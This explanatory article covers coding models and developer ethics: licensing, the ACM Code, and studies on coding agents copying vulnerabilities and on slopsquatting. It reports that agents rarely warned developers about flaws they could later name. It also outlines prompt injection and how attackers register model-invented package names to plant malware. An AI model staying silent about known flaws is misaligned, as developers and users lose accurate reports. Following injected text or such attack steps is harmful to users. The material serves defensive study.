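# Security, licensing and environmental costs of large language models as ethical issues for software developers

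## Coding models, software licences and a developer's duties

A large language model (a "model" for short) is a program trained on large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next, which lets it write both. Software developers began using models at work in large numbers around 2022, when GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, started selling a model-based assistant called Copilot. Early assistants mostly finished a line or a function, while current ones write whole programs, run them and fix what fails.

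Most of the ethical questions about coding with language models concern people who didn't choose to use them. A security flaw in generated code can harm the program's users. The models are trained partly on code that other people published, often on condition that anyone copying it would credit them. Open-source maintainers have to review whatever code strangers submit, and some projects now have rules for AI-assisted code. The data centres that run the models use electricity and water.

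### How a model writes code

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often parts of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After `import num` in a Python file, nearly all the probability falls on `py`, because numpy is a very popular package. After `import` alone, dozens of continuations are reasonable. The software around the model picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same request can produce different code each time, and a researcher who wants to measure how often a model makes a certain mistake has to repeat the request many times.

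The probabilities come from training. A company gathers public code, documentation, forum answers and a great deal of ordinary prose. At each position in this text, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's billions of numerical parameters to make that token slightly more probable. Training lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, −log p is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply. Companies then train the model further on sample answers and on tasks that a computer can mark, such as making a set of tests pass.

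A trained coding model is a set of numerical weights, with no source files and no list of who wrote what. Most of the code it generates is new, in the sense that nobody had written exactly those lines before. But it can reproduce a passage that appeared many times in the training data almost word for word, and may leave out the author's name and licence.

The same calculation produces both real and invented names. When a model suggests a function or package, the calculation ensures only that the name is plausible given the text so far. A person or program can check whether it exists by looking it up. Public code also contains many insecure practices, and a model trained to predict that code learns them along with the good ones. Later training corrects some of this.

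Inference means running a trained model to get output, and the difference between inference and training matters for almost every question of blame. A company trains a model on thousands of chips over weeks or months before releasing it. A developer who uses the model had no part in the training, but sets off inference with every request. Anyone estimating one developer's environmental footprint therefore has to count the inference and decide what share of the training, if any, to add. Copyright also raises separate questions at the two stages. In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers went to court over whether a company needs permission to train on other people's code. Even if no permission is needed, a developer who ships a program containing a long copied passage could still be infringing someone's copyright.

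### What a coding agent adds

A coding agent is a model connected to tools that let it read files, edit code, run commands and install software. It works in a loop. A control program sends the model a text containing general instructions, a description of the available tools and the developer's request, such as fixing a login page. The model outputs either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command to open a file. The control program carries out the command, adds the result to the end of the text and sends it all to the model again. The agent might search for the login code, edit it, run the tests, get an error message and edit the code again. The loop ends when the model's output contains no tool request or when the developer stops it.

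An agent's context, the text the model processes at each step, grows as the work goes on. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the fiftieth step covers 100,000 tokens, and all fifty together cover 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or about 2.5 million. Providers store and reuse much of the earlier computation, so the actual computation rises less steeply than that sum, but a long session with an agent still requires much more of it than a question to a chatbot.

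The agent's security problems also begin with the context, because the developer's request, a colleague's old code, an error message and a stranger's web page all arrive as one sequence of tokens. Companies train their models to give the developer's instructions priority. This works most of the time, but it doesn't strictly separate instructions from text the model is only meant to read. An attacker who can get text into the context can therefore try to include instructions in it, which is known as prompt injection. Since the agent acts with whatever permissions the developer has granted, a bad step can delete files or send passwords to someone else.

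Coding agents are now common. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), published in October by the question-and-answer site for programmers, reports that 66% of respondents who use AI used coding agents. The share among all developers is lower. According to the notes to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow recruits respondents to its surveys mainly through its own website, blog and email list, and frequent visitors to the site are more likely to take part.

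### Copyright and licences

In most countries, a programmer owns the copyright in code as soon as they write it, or their employer does if they wrote it as part of their job, and neither has to register it. Only the owner may copy, change or distribute the code. Other people can therefore read code posted online without a licence, but they have no general right to build on it. A licence is the owner's permission to build on the code, on stated conditions.

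Copyright protects the way a programmer writes a program, but not the idea behind it. Anyone may write a program that sorts a list or guesses the language of a document, even if a competitor did it earlier. This is the basis of the clean-room rewrite, in which people who have never seen the original code write a new version from a specification. It is often hard to separate expression from function in software, because there may be only a few sensible ways to write efficient code for a small task.

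Permissive licences, one of the two families of open-source licence, allow almost any use if the copyright notice is kept. The MIT licence, one of the most common, lets anyone use, change and sell the code, even inside a closed commercial product, provided that every copy or substantial portion includes the copyright notice and the licence text. The author gets only credit and a disclaimer of liability.

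A copyleft licence also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share it under the same terms, with the source code. The best known is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which applies to the whole of any program that incorporates GPL code. The Free Software Foundation wrote a milder version, the Lesser General Public License (LGPL), for libraries, which are code that other programs call. A company may use an LGPL library in a closed product, but it must let customers replace the library with their own modified copy. If the company distributes a changed version of the library, it must also publish the changes under the LGPL. An author choosing between the MIT licence and the LGPL is therefore deciding whether others must share the improvements they distribute.

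Under the GPL, a company that modifies a program and runs it only on its own servers does not have to share the source code, because it has not distributed the program. The Affero GPL (AGPL) requires the company to offer the source code to people who use the modified program over a network. A source-available licence lets people read the code but forbids some uses, often commercial competition, so it does not count as open source.

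Only the copyright holders can change a project's licence. In an old project with many contributors, there may be dozens of them, some of whom can no longer be reached. Even after a change, people who received an earlier open-source version may generally keep using it on the old terms.

### Dependencies and package registries

Most programs rely on dependencies, which are packages written by other people that the program needs in order to run. Those packages have dependencies of their own, so a developer who adds twenty packages to a web application may end up installing several hundred, each with its own licence and maintainers.

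Developers install packages by name from a package registry, a public service such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The command `pip install requests` fetches whatever package holds the name "requests" on PyPI, along with everything it depends on. Almost anyone can publish a package under an unused name, usually without prior human review, and installing a package can immediately run code on the developer's machine. A developer who gets a name wrong may therefore run a stranger's code rather than just see the installation fail. An agent that installs software on its own can do the same without anyone checking.

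### What the ACM Code of Ethics asks

The law leaves many questions about coding models open, and professional ethics covers some of them. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional organisation for people in computing, replaced its 1992 code of ethics with the current *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (ACM, 2018). The code consists of numbered principles, each with a short commentary, and four or five of them apply directly to work with coding models.

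Principle 1.2 of the ACM Code of Ethics is "Avoid harm". The ACM defines harm as any negative consequence, especially a significant and unjust one, including damage to property, information and the environment. Those responsible for harm should undo or reduce it as far as they can, even if it was unintended. The Code is written for people, so a developer can hardly pass this duty to an AI agent.

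Under principle 2.9, professionals should "design and implement systems that are robustly and usably secure". According to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*, a company acts unethically under the new rules if it sells an internet-connected thermostat with no plan for delivering security patches. By the same standard, a developer who releases generated code has a duty to its users to maintain the code as well as check it before release. Principle 2.5 calls for thorough evaluation of systems and their risks, and ACM singled out machine learning there as needing extraordinary care.

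Principle 1.5 of ACM's code, which begins "Respect the work required to produce new ideas", covers other people's creative work. *ACM's Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals* quotes the commentary on this principle, which tells professionals to "credit the creators of ideas, inventions, work and artifacts" and to respect copyrights and licence agreements. This seems to count against a tool whose output doesn't credit anyone. The same commentary also says that the public good requires some exceptions to a creator's control, and that professionals should not unduly oppose reasonable uses of their work. Both supporters and opponents of training on public code can therefore cite it.

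In principle 1.1 of its Code, on contributing to society and human well-being, ACM asks professionals to promote environmental sustainability locally and globally. The Code gives developers a reason to consider whether an afternoon of agent use is worth its electricity, but it provides no threshold or method for deciding.

According to Xconomy, the new ACM guidelines include a duty to challenge company rules, and even laws, that cause unjustifiable harm to people or the environment, so an employer's instruction does not settle such matters. The Code has limited force, however, because ACM can discipline only its own members, and many developers do not belong to it.

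### What developers say worries them

Early research mainly examined why developers adopted these tools. In *Navigating the Complexity of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, Russo (2024) surveyed 100 software engineers in 2023, then statistically tested the resulting theory on data from 183. Adoption depended most on whether a tool fitted the way people already worked. Perceived usefulness and the influence of colleagues mattered less than Russo had expected. In the earlier studies that Russo reviewed, developers hesitated over security and the difficulty of integrating the tools, and legal compliance was a concern in one article. All of this research predates the common use of agents, which limits its value as guidance now.

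DORA, a Google research programme on how teams deliver software, put the question about worries directly. Storer (2025), in *Concerns beyond the accuracy of AI output*, described eight interviews of about 90 minutes each, in which developers talked about any concern other than wrong answers. The researchers sorted the replies into eleven categories, and at least half of the participants raised each of these five:

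| Concern | Participants (of 8) |
|---|---|
| Private data leaking through training | 5 |
| Loss of one's own skills | 5 |
| Loss of developers' jobs | 4 |
| Malicious use, including prompt injection | 4 |
| Effects on the culture of development | 4 |

The interviews help show what people worry about, but eight participants are too few to show how common each worry is in a population of millions. Some participants feared for their employer's data even where the terms of service ruled out training on it, because they suspected a loophole in the wording. Those who spoke of job losses did not think their own jobs were in danger. Credit for code came up under culture. One participant liked being able to say "Hey, this was part of my code!" and saw attribution as a way for good programmers to find work.

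Concern about jobs also appears in larger surveys. In the State of Web Dev AI survey, which had 7,258 respondents, job loss topped the list of general AI risks, and military use and environmental impact were also prominent (Greif, 2026, *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026*). According to the survey's own summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026), a survey about AI probably attracts developers who already use AI and care about it.

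Accuracy remains a common concern. Of the 14,304 people who answered the question on trust in Stack Overflow's survey (2026), 48% trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and 12% did not trust it for most work tasks. Stack Overflow reported that 87% had some level of trust, up from 31% a year earlier. That figure uses a broad definition of trust, since it includes the 16% who trust AI only for low-risk tasks.

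Licences get much less attention. DORA's five leading categories touch on them only through the wish for credit, and they are not among the three risks that Greif picked out. Neither list includes the extra work for maintainers. This may be because the respondents are mostly users of the tools, while lost attribution and bad contributions harm other people.

Developers seem to mention the environment more often when someone asks about it. It was not among DORA's five, but *Developers want more sustainable AI* (Doerrfeld, 2026) reports that 71% of 1,039 active GitHub users in the United States were concerned about the environmental impact of AI systems when GitHub and the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication surveyed them. A survey about climate change invites that reply, so the answers about the respondents' own work are more informative. Of those surveyed, 63% called the effect of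 their coding practices small, and respondents gave more of the responsibility to governments, cloud providers, technology companies and employers, but 80% were interested in tools that would help them write more energy-efficient code.

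## When a coding agent copies flaws already in the code

When a developer asks a coding agent for a new feature, the agent usually reads the surrounding code first and then writes something similar. Developers generally want this, because a program is easier to maintain when all its parts follow the same conventions. But if the existing code contains a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit, the agent may copy it along with the conventions. The program's users then bear the risk, usually without knowing that an agent wrote the code.

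Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured this effect in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026). They gave agents the same task in different versions of a repository, the folder that holds a project's code. The versions differed only in how secure the related code was, so a consistent difference in the agents' work must come from that code.

### The same task in different surroundings

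The more realistic half of the study uses five open-source projects in C and C++, including the video software FFmpeg and the smart-card software OpenSC. Programs in these languages can write past the end of the memory set aside for some data, which may crash the program or let an attacker take control. Sun and colleagues cut out the code around known flaws of this kind, described what the missing code should do and asked an agent to write it. Each project also had code elsewhere that did a similar job. The researchers prepared one copy of the project with a secure version of that code and one with an insecure version, which gave 20 pairs of tasks.

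One of the OpenSC tasks turns on a bounds check, which tests whether data will fit before the program writes it. The function takes a path, a row of bytes that identifies a file on the card, and adds a two-byte file number to the end. Simplified, the secure version looks like this:

```c
if (len >= MAX - 2) return ERROR;
path[len++] = id / 256;
path[len++] = id % 256;
```

Suppose the array has room for 16 bytes, in positions 0 to 15. If the path already has 15 bytes, the second line fills position 15 and the third writes to position 16, which belongs to other data. The first line prevents this by stopping with an error if the path has 14 bytes or more. OpenSC has a nearly identical function for another make of card. When that function included the check, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol copied the whole block and the researchers' attack failed. When the check was missing, the same model copied the block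 without it, and the attack crashed the program.

The other half of the study is more artificial but easier to control. The agents wrote 96 web backends, the server-side part of web applications, with 24 in each of four programming frameworks. Up to five finished applications were in neighbouring folders. The new application didn't need them and the basic prompt didn't mention them, so the researchers could also run each task without them.

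Sun and colleagues score each attempt by multiplying ones and zeros:

score = works × resists attack 1 × resists attack 2 × …

"Works" is 1 if the program does its job, and each of the other factors is 1 if an attack for that type of flaw fails. A single zero makes the score zero, so an agent gets no credit for a program that is safe because it does nothing, or for one that works but is open to attack. The average over all attempts is the share of code that is both correct and secure. A backend counted as working if it passed functional tests. The C and C++ tasks were less strict, since the project only had to build and then survive an input known to trigger the original flaw.

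### How much the old code mattered

Each agent attempted every C and C++ task five times in each version, for a total of 100 attempts per version. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91 attempts when the related code was secure and in 42 when it was insecure. Sun and colleagues write this as a decline of 49.0%, but this gap, like all the others they report, is in percentage points. The number of successes fell by more than half.

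| Setting | Comparison | Average difference (points) | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backends | Insecure neighbours against none | −3.4 | −2.1 (Claude Opus 5) to −4.5 (GLM 5.3) |
| Backends | Secure neighbours against none | +4.4 | +1.4 (GLM 5.3) to +9.0 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| C and C++ | Insecure related code against secure | −35.4 | −25.0 to −49.0 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

Three agents did the backend tasks. The same three and two newer agents, which used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did the C and C++ tasks. All five did worse when the related code was insecure.

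The 3.4-point average for backends is relative to an empty project, while the 35.4-point average for C and C++ is relative to a secure one, so the two are not directly comparable. For backends, the difference between secure and insecure neighbours is 7.8 points, which is still much less than 35.4. Sun and colleagues point out that an agent had to study the surrounding code to complete a C or C++ task but could ignore the neighbouring backends.

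The 35 points apply to tasks where the agent has similar code to copy, so they don't measure the usual effect of using an agent. Of 804 known flaws that were otherwise suitable, only 253 had similar code elsewhere in the same project, and the researchers picked their 20 after checking about 50 of those by hand.

The agents picked up particular patterns from bad code nearby and did not become less careful in general. When the neighbouring backends had only types of flaw that the attacks on the new application did not cover, the new application's security changed little and in no consistent direction. Some flaws also appear without any bad example nearby. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) found that a model often repeats the same flaws across unrelated applications.

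Sun and colleagues warn that a project's security could decline steadily as copied flaws serve as models for later changes. That is plausible, but they tested only a single step and did not follow any project through a series of changes. They advise developers to fix known vulnerabilities before giving an agent new work in the same code.

### Asking for secure code

A developer can also ask the agent to be careful. Sun and colleagues separately tested the instruction "Be careful when using existing code, and don't bring in bugs from it" and a general reminder to follow good security practice. On the C and C++ tasks, either one narrowed the gap between success rates next to secure and insecure code for every agent, but gaps of 11 to 32 points remained. With the general reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all its attempts next to secure code, and its success rate next to insecure code rose from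 42% to 68%.

Asking the agent to follow the project's existing style widened the gap instead, to between 39 and 55 points. This is an ordinary request, and a developer who makes it probably isn't thinking about security. The warning about bugs also had a drawback. In the backend tasks, agents that received it benefited less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow the existing style, so the warning seems to have made them rely less on all existing code, good or bad.

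Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tested a longer instruction on complete programs. Two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, each built 100 web applications twice, once from a plain description and once with an extra paragraph of security requirements, such as hashing passwords and checking all user input. Andročec ran the same scanners, which look for known signs of insecurity, on all 400 applications. The extra paragraph cut the average from about 20 findings per application to between 13 and 14, with little difference between the agents. Much of the improvement came from fixing simple problems like missing security headers, but high-severity findings in the applications' own code also fell, from 103 to 54.

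The agents met the requirements partly by installing more packages. The average number of direct dependencies rose from about three to more than six, and high-severity warnings about known flaws in dependencies rose from 198 to 344. Some of the packages served no purpose. In 38 pairs of applications whose descriptions mentioned no users or accounts, Andročec found a login or session package in 36 of those built with the security paragraph and 17 of those built without it. Each added package also gives the agent another chance to invent the name of a package that doesn't exist.

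The number of warnings per dependency did not rise, and the warnings from newly added packages all traced back to three of them. The twelve applications that used alternatives to those three had no high-severity warnings. Developers might therefore benefit from naming packages as well as protections in the prompt, though Andročec noticed this pattern only afterwards, and twelve applications is a small sample.

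Stricter code can also fail to work as intended. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, gave models security requirements selected for each task from a manual Farinha had written. The share of 59 Python tasks that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. But the number that passed both these and all the functional tests rose only from 12 to 18, which could be chance, and in a separate test with 28 web backends it rose from 17 to 18. Some of the functional failures reflect problems with the tests more than with the code. For example, one program required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used `pass1`.

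Farinha ran each task only once with the requirements and once without, and single attempts vary a good deal. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) compared 204 pairs of attempts with and without a malicious instruction file. In 15 pairs, only the attempt with the file was secure, and in another 15, only the attempt without it was.

### What the agents said about their choices

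Sun and colleagues also questioned three of the agents about their vulnerable C and C++ code. They asked whether the new code contained any bugs in one copy of the conversation, and why the agent had written it that way in another. They also checked whether the agent's original closing message had warned the developer about the flaw.

| Agent | Named the flaw when asked for bugs | Said it had followed similar, vulnerable code | Had warned the developer unprompted |
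|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0% |

On average, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases and reported following existing code in 76.5%. For the first figure, the researchers counted only reviews that identified the exact flaw, not vague warnings. But they asked only about code they already knew to be vulnerable, so the 69.9% doesn't show how often an agent would report bugs in sound code. The sample was also small, with at most 60 attempts per agent.

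An agent's explanation of why it did something is weak evidence on its own, but here it matches the experiment, which had already shown that changing the related code changes the result. Sun and colleagues conclude that the agents put consistency with the project ahead of security, even when they could recognise the flaw.

The zeros in the last column are probably the most useful figures for a developer. The lack of a warning from an agent doesn't show that its code is safe, even if the agent could name the flaw when asked. Asking for a review as a separate step takes very little effort, and Sun and colleagues suggest building one into the agents' software. They did not test whether the agents would then repair the flaw correctly, so someone still has to check the result.

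### Earlier studies, from Copilot onwards

Researchers saw an early form of this copying when the tools were much simpler. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, had GitHub Copilot complete programs in situations where a security mistake was likely. According to Andročec, they used 89 such situations and found about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs vulnerable. The researchers chose these situations because they were risky, so the 40% is not an estimate for all of Copilot's code. Sun and colleagues note that, in the same study, placing a secure or a vulnerable example in Copilot's prompt changed the security of what it wrote next.

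Copilot only made suggestions, so a programmer might have caught the bad ones. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) tested this by giving people security-related programming tasks. Participants with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

By contrast, *Lost at C* (Sandoval et al., 2022) tested programmers with an early OpenAI model, code-cushman-001, and found no significant difference in security between those with and without an assistant, according to *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026). Morkonda and colleagues add that the tasks involved low-level work with pointers and arrays in C, so the result may not apply to other kinds of programming. The tasks could explain the different result, but nobody has shown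 that they do.

Both user studies are now mainly of historical interest because their participants used assistants much weaker than current agents. The overconfidence that Perry and colleagues found may matter more now, though, because an agent can deliver a whole feature that passes its tests but contains an unreported flaw.

### Agents compared with people in real projects

The ETH Zurich study and Andročec's experiment cannot show whether agents write less secure code than people, because no human programmers did the same tasks. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) compared changes that agents and people contributed to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Per line of source code, a scanner reported 1.14 times as many security problems in the agents' changes as in the people's, and 1.51 times as many high-severity ones.

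Xia and Miller also tracked later changes to the code. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human-written lines. Security fixes changed the agents' lines at a rate 20% higher than the human rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 18% lower to 75% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. These figures also leave out flaws that nobody has found yet.

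Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found a more favourable result for agents in an earlier set of 37,623 pull requests (proposed changes to a project), dating from December 2024 to July 2025. Among those that could be scanned, 2.9% of the agents' pull requests contained at least one suspicious pattern, compared with 4.6% of the human ones. The rate for individual agents ranged from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code. Claude Code's pull requests were also much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52 for people, and a larger change has more places for a suspicious pattern to appear.

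The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Kraishan counted pull requests with any suspicious pattern, while Xia and Miller counted findings per line. Kraishan's data also showed negligible differences between agents and people when measured per line. Kraishan searched for only eight types of weakness. Xia and Miller's data are more recent, so they are a better guide to current agents.

In both studies, developers chose which tasks to give an agent, so differences between agent and human code may partly reflect differences in the tasks. Some of the code counted as human-written may also have come from a model, since people can paste in generated code without saying so. This would tend to hide a real difference between the two.

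Scanners make many mistakes too. They compare source code with a list of rules without running it, so they can check thousands of changes but miss anything the rules don't describe. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an older test on Copilot's code in which a scanner found the weakness in question in 18.46% of samples, while people who read the same code found it in 73.84%. Scanners also raise false alarms, and Andročec set aside 832 of 7,553 findings as probable ones. Given these errors, 14% more findings is a modest difference, but the 51% figure for high-severity findings is harder to dismiss.

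A successful attack, like those in the ETH Zurich study, is much stronger evidence, because it proves that the flaw exists and can be exploited. But a failed attack rules out very little, since the researchers test only for the flaws they thought of. Field data have the advantage of covering code that projects accepted, with whatever review it received. That review seems to matter. In Xia and Miller's data, each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of changes merged without review went with about 6% more later rework of agents' lines relative to human ones. This is a correlation, and it covers rework of every kind, not only for security.

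### Whether newer models write safer code

Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven companies, released between February 2024 and August 2026. They asked each model for short functions that involved some security risk, without mentioning security, then ran a functional test and an attack on each of the 380,800 results. Their main measure is the gap between the share of programs that work and the share that both work and withstand the attack. If 90 of 100 programs work and 70 of those are secure, the gap is 0.20.

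Every company's newest models produced more code that was both working and secure than its oldest models did. But no company closed the gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that were also secure. Among the companies' newest leading models, this gap ranged from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of working programs rose from 0.69 to 0.94 and the share of secure ones rose by about as much, so the gap hardly changed. Models whose weights anyone can download did not do consistently worse than closed ones.

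An upgrade can also bring back an old flaw. In these tests, code from OpenAI's GPT-4o never read past the end of its data, but code from the company's newest models sometimes did. Almost every model produced code that wrote users' text into log files without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested models on single functions rather than agents in large projects, and they included none of Anthropic's models. Their advice to repeat security checks after every change of model still seems sound, because a model can improve on average and still get worse on the particular flaw a program is exposed to.

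The choice of library can matter more than the choice of model. In tasks that required checking a digital signature, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the Python ones. The insecure programs checked the signature with the right key but accepted any algorithm of the expected family. The Python library requires the programmer to name an algorithm before it decodes anything, so nearly every model named a specific one.

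## Invented package names that attackers can register

Models sometimes choose a library that does not exist, and an attacker can register the invented name before a developer tries to install it. Developers call this slopsquatting, a word that Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation suggested in April 2025, according to Nesbitt (2025). The word combines "slop", slang for careless AI output, with "typosquatting", the older trick of registering misspelt names of popular packages.

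### How the attack works

An attacker asks one or more models ordinary programming questions, collects the package names in the answers and looks each one up in the registry. Any name that isn't there may be available to register. The attacker publishes a package under one of these names and includes malicious code, such as code that steals passwords. Later, a developer asks a similar question and gets the same name. When the developer or a coding agent runs the install command, the registry delivers the attacker's package.

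The registry accepts the attacker's upload under its normal rules, and the developer's own command fetches the malware. The attacker doesn't need to break into a system or tamper with the model. Unlike prompt injection, the attack also doesn't require getting text into an agent's context.

The attack depends on models inventing the same names repeatedly. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) reran 500 prompts that had led a model to invent a package, ten times each. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can find the recurring names by running the same prompt several times.

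People can also spread an invented name by copying it. Eriksen (2026) describes `react-codeshift` in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. This npm name appeared in 237 GitHub repositories although nobody had published the package. A model had apparently merged the names of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, while writing instruction files for coding agents, and other people had copied the files without checking them. Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, registered the name in January 2026 with an empty package. After the first day, when automatic scanners fetch every new package, it still got one to four downloads a day. Eriksen attributes these downloads to agents following the instructions, though download counts don't show who is downloading.

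### How often models invent names

Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, the commercial models, all from OpenAI, invented 5.2% of the packages they named, while open models, whose weights anyone can download, invented 21.7%.

Those models are long out of date. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 outputs. About half of the questions came from Stack Overflow, and a model had written the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The five models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned.

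At Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of 3.63%, about 36 of every 1,000 package mentions would be invented. At the 2024 averages, the count would be 52 for commercial models and 217 for open ones.

| Model | Invented per 1,000 mentions | Python only | JavaScript only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36 | 44 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 51 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 56 | 27 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48 | 55 | 29 |
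| GPT-5.4-mini | 50 | 60 | 27 |

The same name can account for many mentions. Claude Haiku 4.5's 1,098 invented mentions, for instance, involved 605 different names.

The main improvement since 2024 has been in open models. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, did about as well as the closed ones. The lowest rate in 2026 is almost the same as the lowest in 2024, which was GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%. The comparison is only approximate because Spracklen and colleagues got most of their package names by asking the models which packages a task needed, whereas Churilov took them from the install commands and import statements in the outputs.

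How many invented names a developer sees will depend on the work. The rate was 2.3% to 3.1% on the Stack Overflow questions and about 5% on the model-written ones. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) found almost no invented packages when six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did realistic tasks from a standard benchmark. The risk therefore seems concentrated in unusual requests, where a developer is also less likely to know the right package.

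Churilov's models were not the strongest of late 2026. Two were small, cheap versions, and all were older than the Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra agents in the ETH Zurich study. The models also answered without looking anything up. A coding agent can search the registry or notice that an install has failed, so its final code may contain fewer invented names than these figures suggest. Agents are not necessarily safer overall, because an agent that tries a name to see whether it works will run the attacker's package if there is one.

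### Names that all five models invented

All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. In the 2024 study, 81% of the invented names each came from only one model, so an attacker who registered one would mostly have reached that model's users. An attacker who registers a shared name could reach customers of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with one upload.

Churilov suggests that the models learned some of these names from the same tutorials and forum posts, which often call a package by an informal name. The models may also extend a real naming convention too far. More than half of the 104 names differ from a registered package's name by one character.

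Attackers cannot register some of these names. Four of the npm names begin with the Ember project's prefix, which only its members can publish under. PyPI also blocks some names, but its security team reviewed an earlier version of the list, and Churilov does not estimate how many of the current PyPI names an outsider could register.

### Checking against the live registries

To count invented names, Churilov first compared the names that models gave with package lists saved in 2025, which lacked packages registered since. The November 2026 version of the study uses the live registries instead. A name counts as missing only if two separate lookups both fail to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If the package exists, its creation date shows whether it was there when the model named it.

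Churilov also removed correct import statements from the count. In Python, the name in an import statement can differ from the package name. A program that uses the image library `opencv-python` contains the line `import cv2`, so a simple search for a package called `cv2` would treat correct code as a mistake.

Together, these corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, they removed 296 mentions, including 189 correct import names, 51 names of packages that already existed and 44 names that no registry would accept. Import names were the largest correction for every model. Some rarer import names probably remain in the count, since Churilov's matching table covers only about 1,157.

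Other studies have had similar trouble. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) report that earlier methods counted modules that come with the programming language, such as Python's `math`, as invented packages. This raised the measured rates of invented packages for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov checked for the same mistake and found none.

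### Whether anyone registers the names

From the creation dates, Churilov also found that people went on to register 25 of the 2,282 invented names by November 2026, or about 1% in six months.

On 30 April 2026, Churilov published the list of shared names by mistake, a day after reporting them privately to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket. The list stayed online until November. If attackers look for such lists, they should have registered the published names more often than the unpublished ones.

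There was no sign that published names were registered more often than unpublished ones. Someone had registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group. The main test compared published names with names that exactly four of the five models had invented, matched by length and by how often they occurred. In this test, 0 of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 comparison names had been registered. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6.9 percentage points fewer registrations among the published names to 2.5 points more.

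That is weak support for publishing such lists. Churilov calculated that the groups were large enough to reliably detect only a big effect, such as a rise from 1% to 10.5%. The list's archived copy had only 20 downloads, so few attackers may have seen it. Spracklen and colleagues shared their full list only with verified researchers, which still looks like the more careful choice.

Researchers and defenders also reserve invented names, so a registration does not prove an attack. Of the 25 new packages, npm removed one for malware, one was a declared reservation and one was empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22.

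The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the test. For 13 of them, npm had replaced the malware with a harmless placeholder, which should keep attackers out as long as it stays there. The other ten were on PyPI, which had removed the packages. Attackers may have chosen these names because models suggest them, or the models may have learned them from text written while the packages existed. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

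There is less evidence of actual harm than of risk. In August 2026 an attacker published hundreds of malicious packages on npm. A researcher told The Hacker News (2026) that their names "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated" words. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) describes names assembled from recurring terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl", and gives no evidence that any model suggests them. The campaign shows how easily an attacker can publish packages in bulk, but it isn't a confirmed case of slopsquatting.

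### What the defences can do

Checking that a package exists before installing it, which is the usual advice, gives almost no protection at the moment of installation. If nobody has registered the name, the command fails anyway, and if an attacker has registered it, the check succeeds. The check is more useful for names already in code or instruction files, such as `react-codeshift`, because a developer can remove them before anyone registers them.

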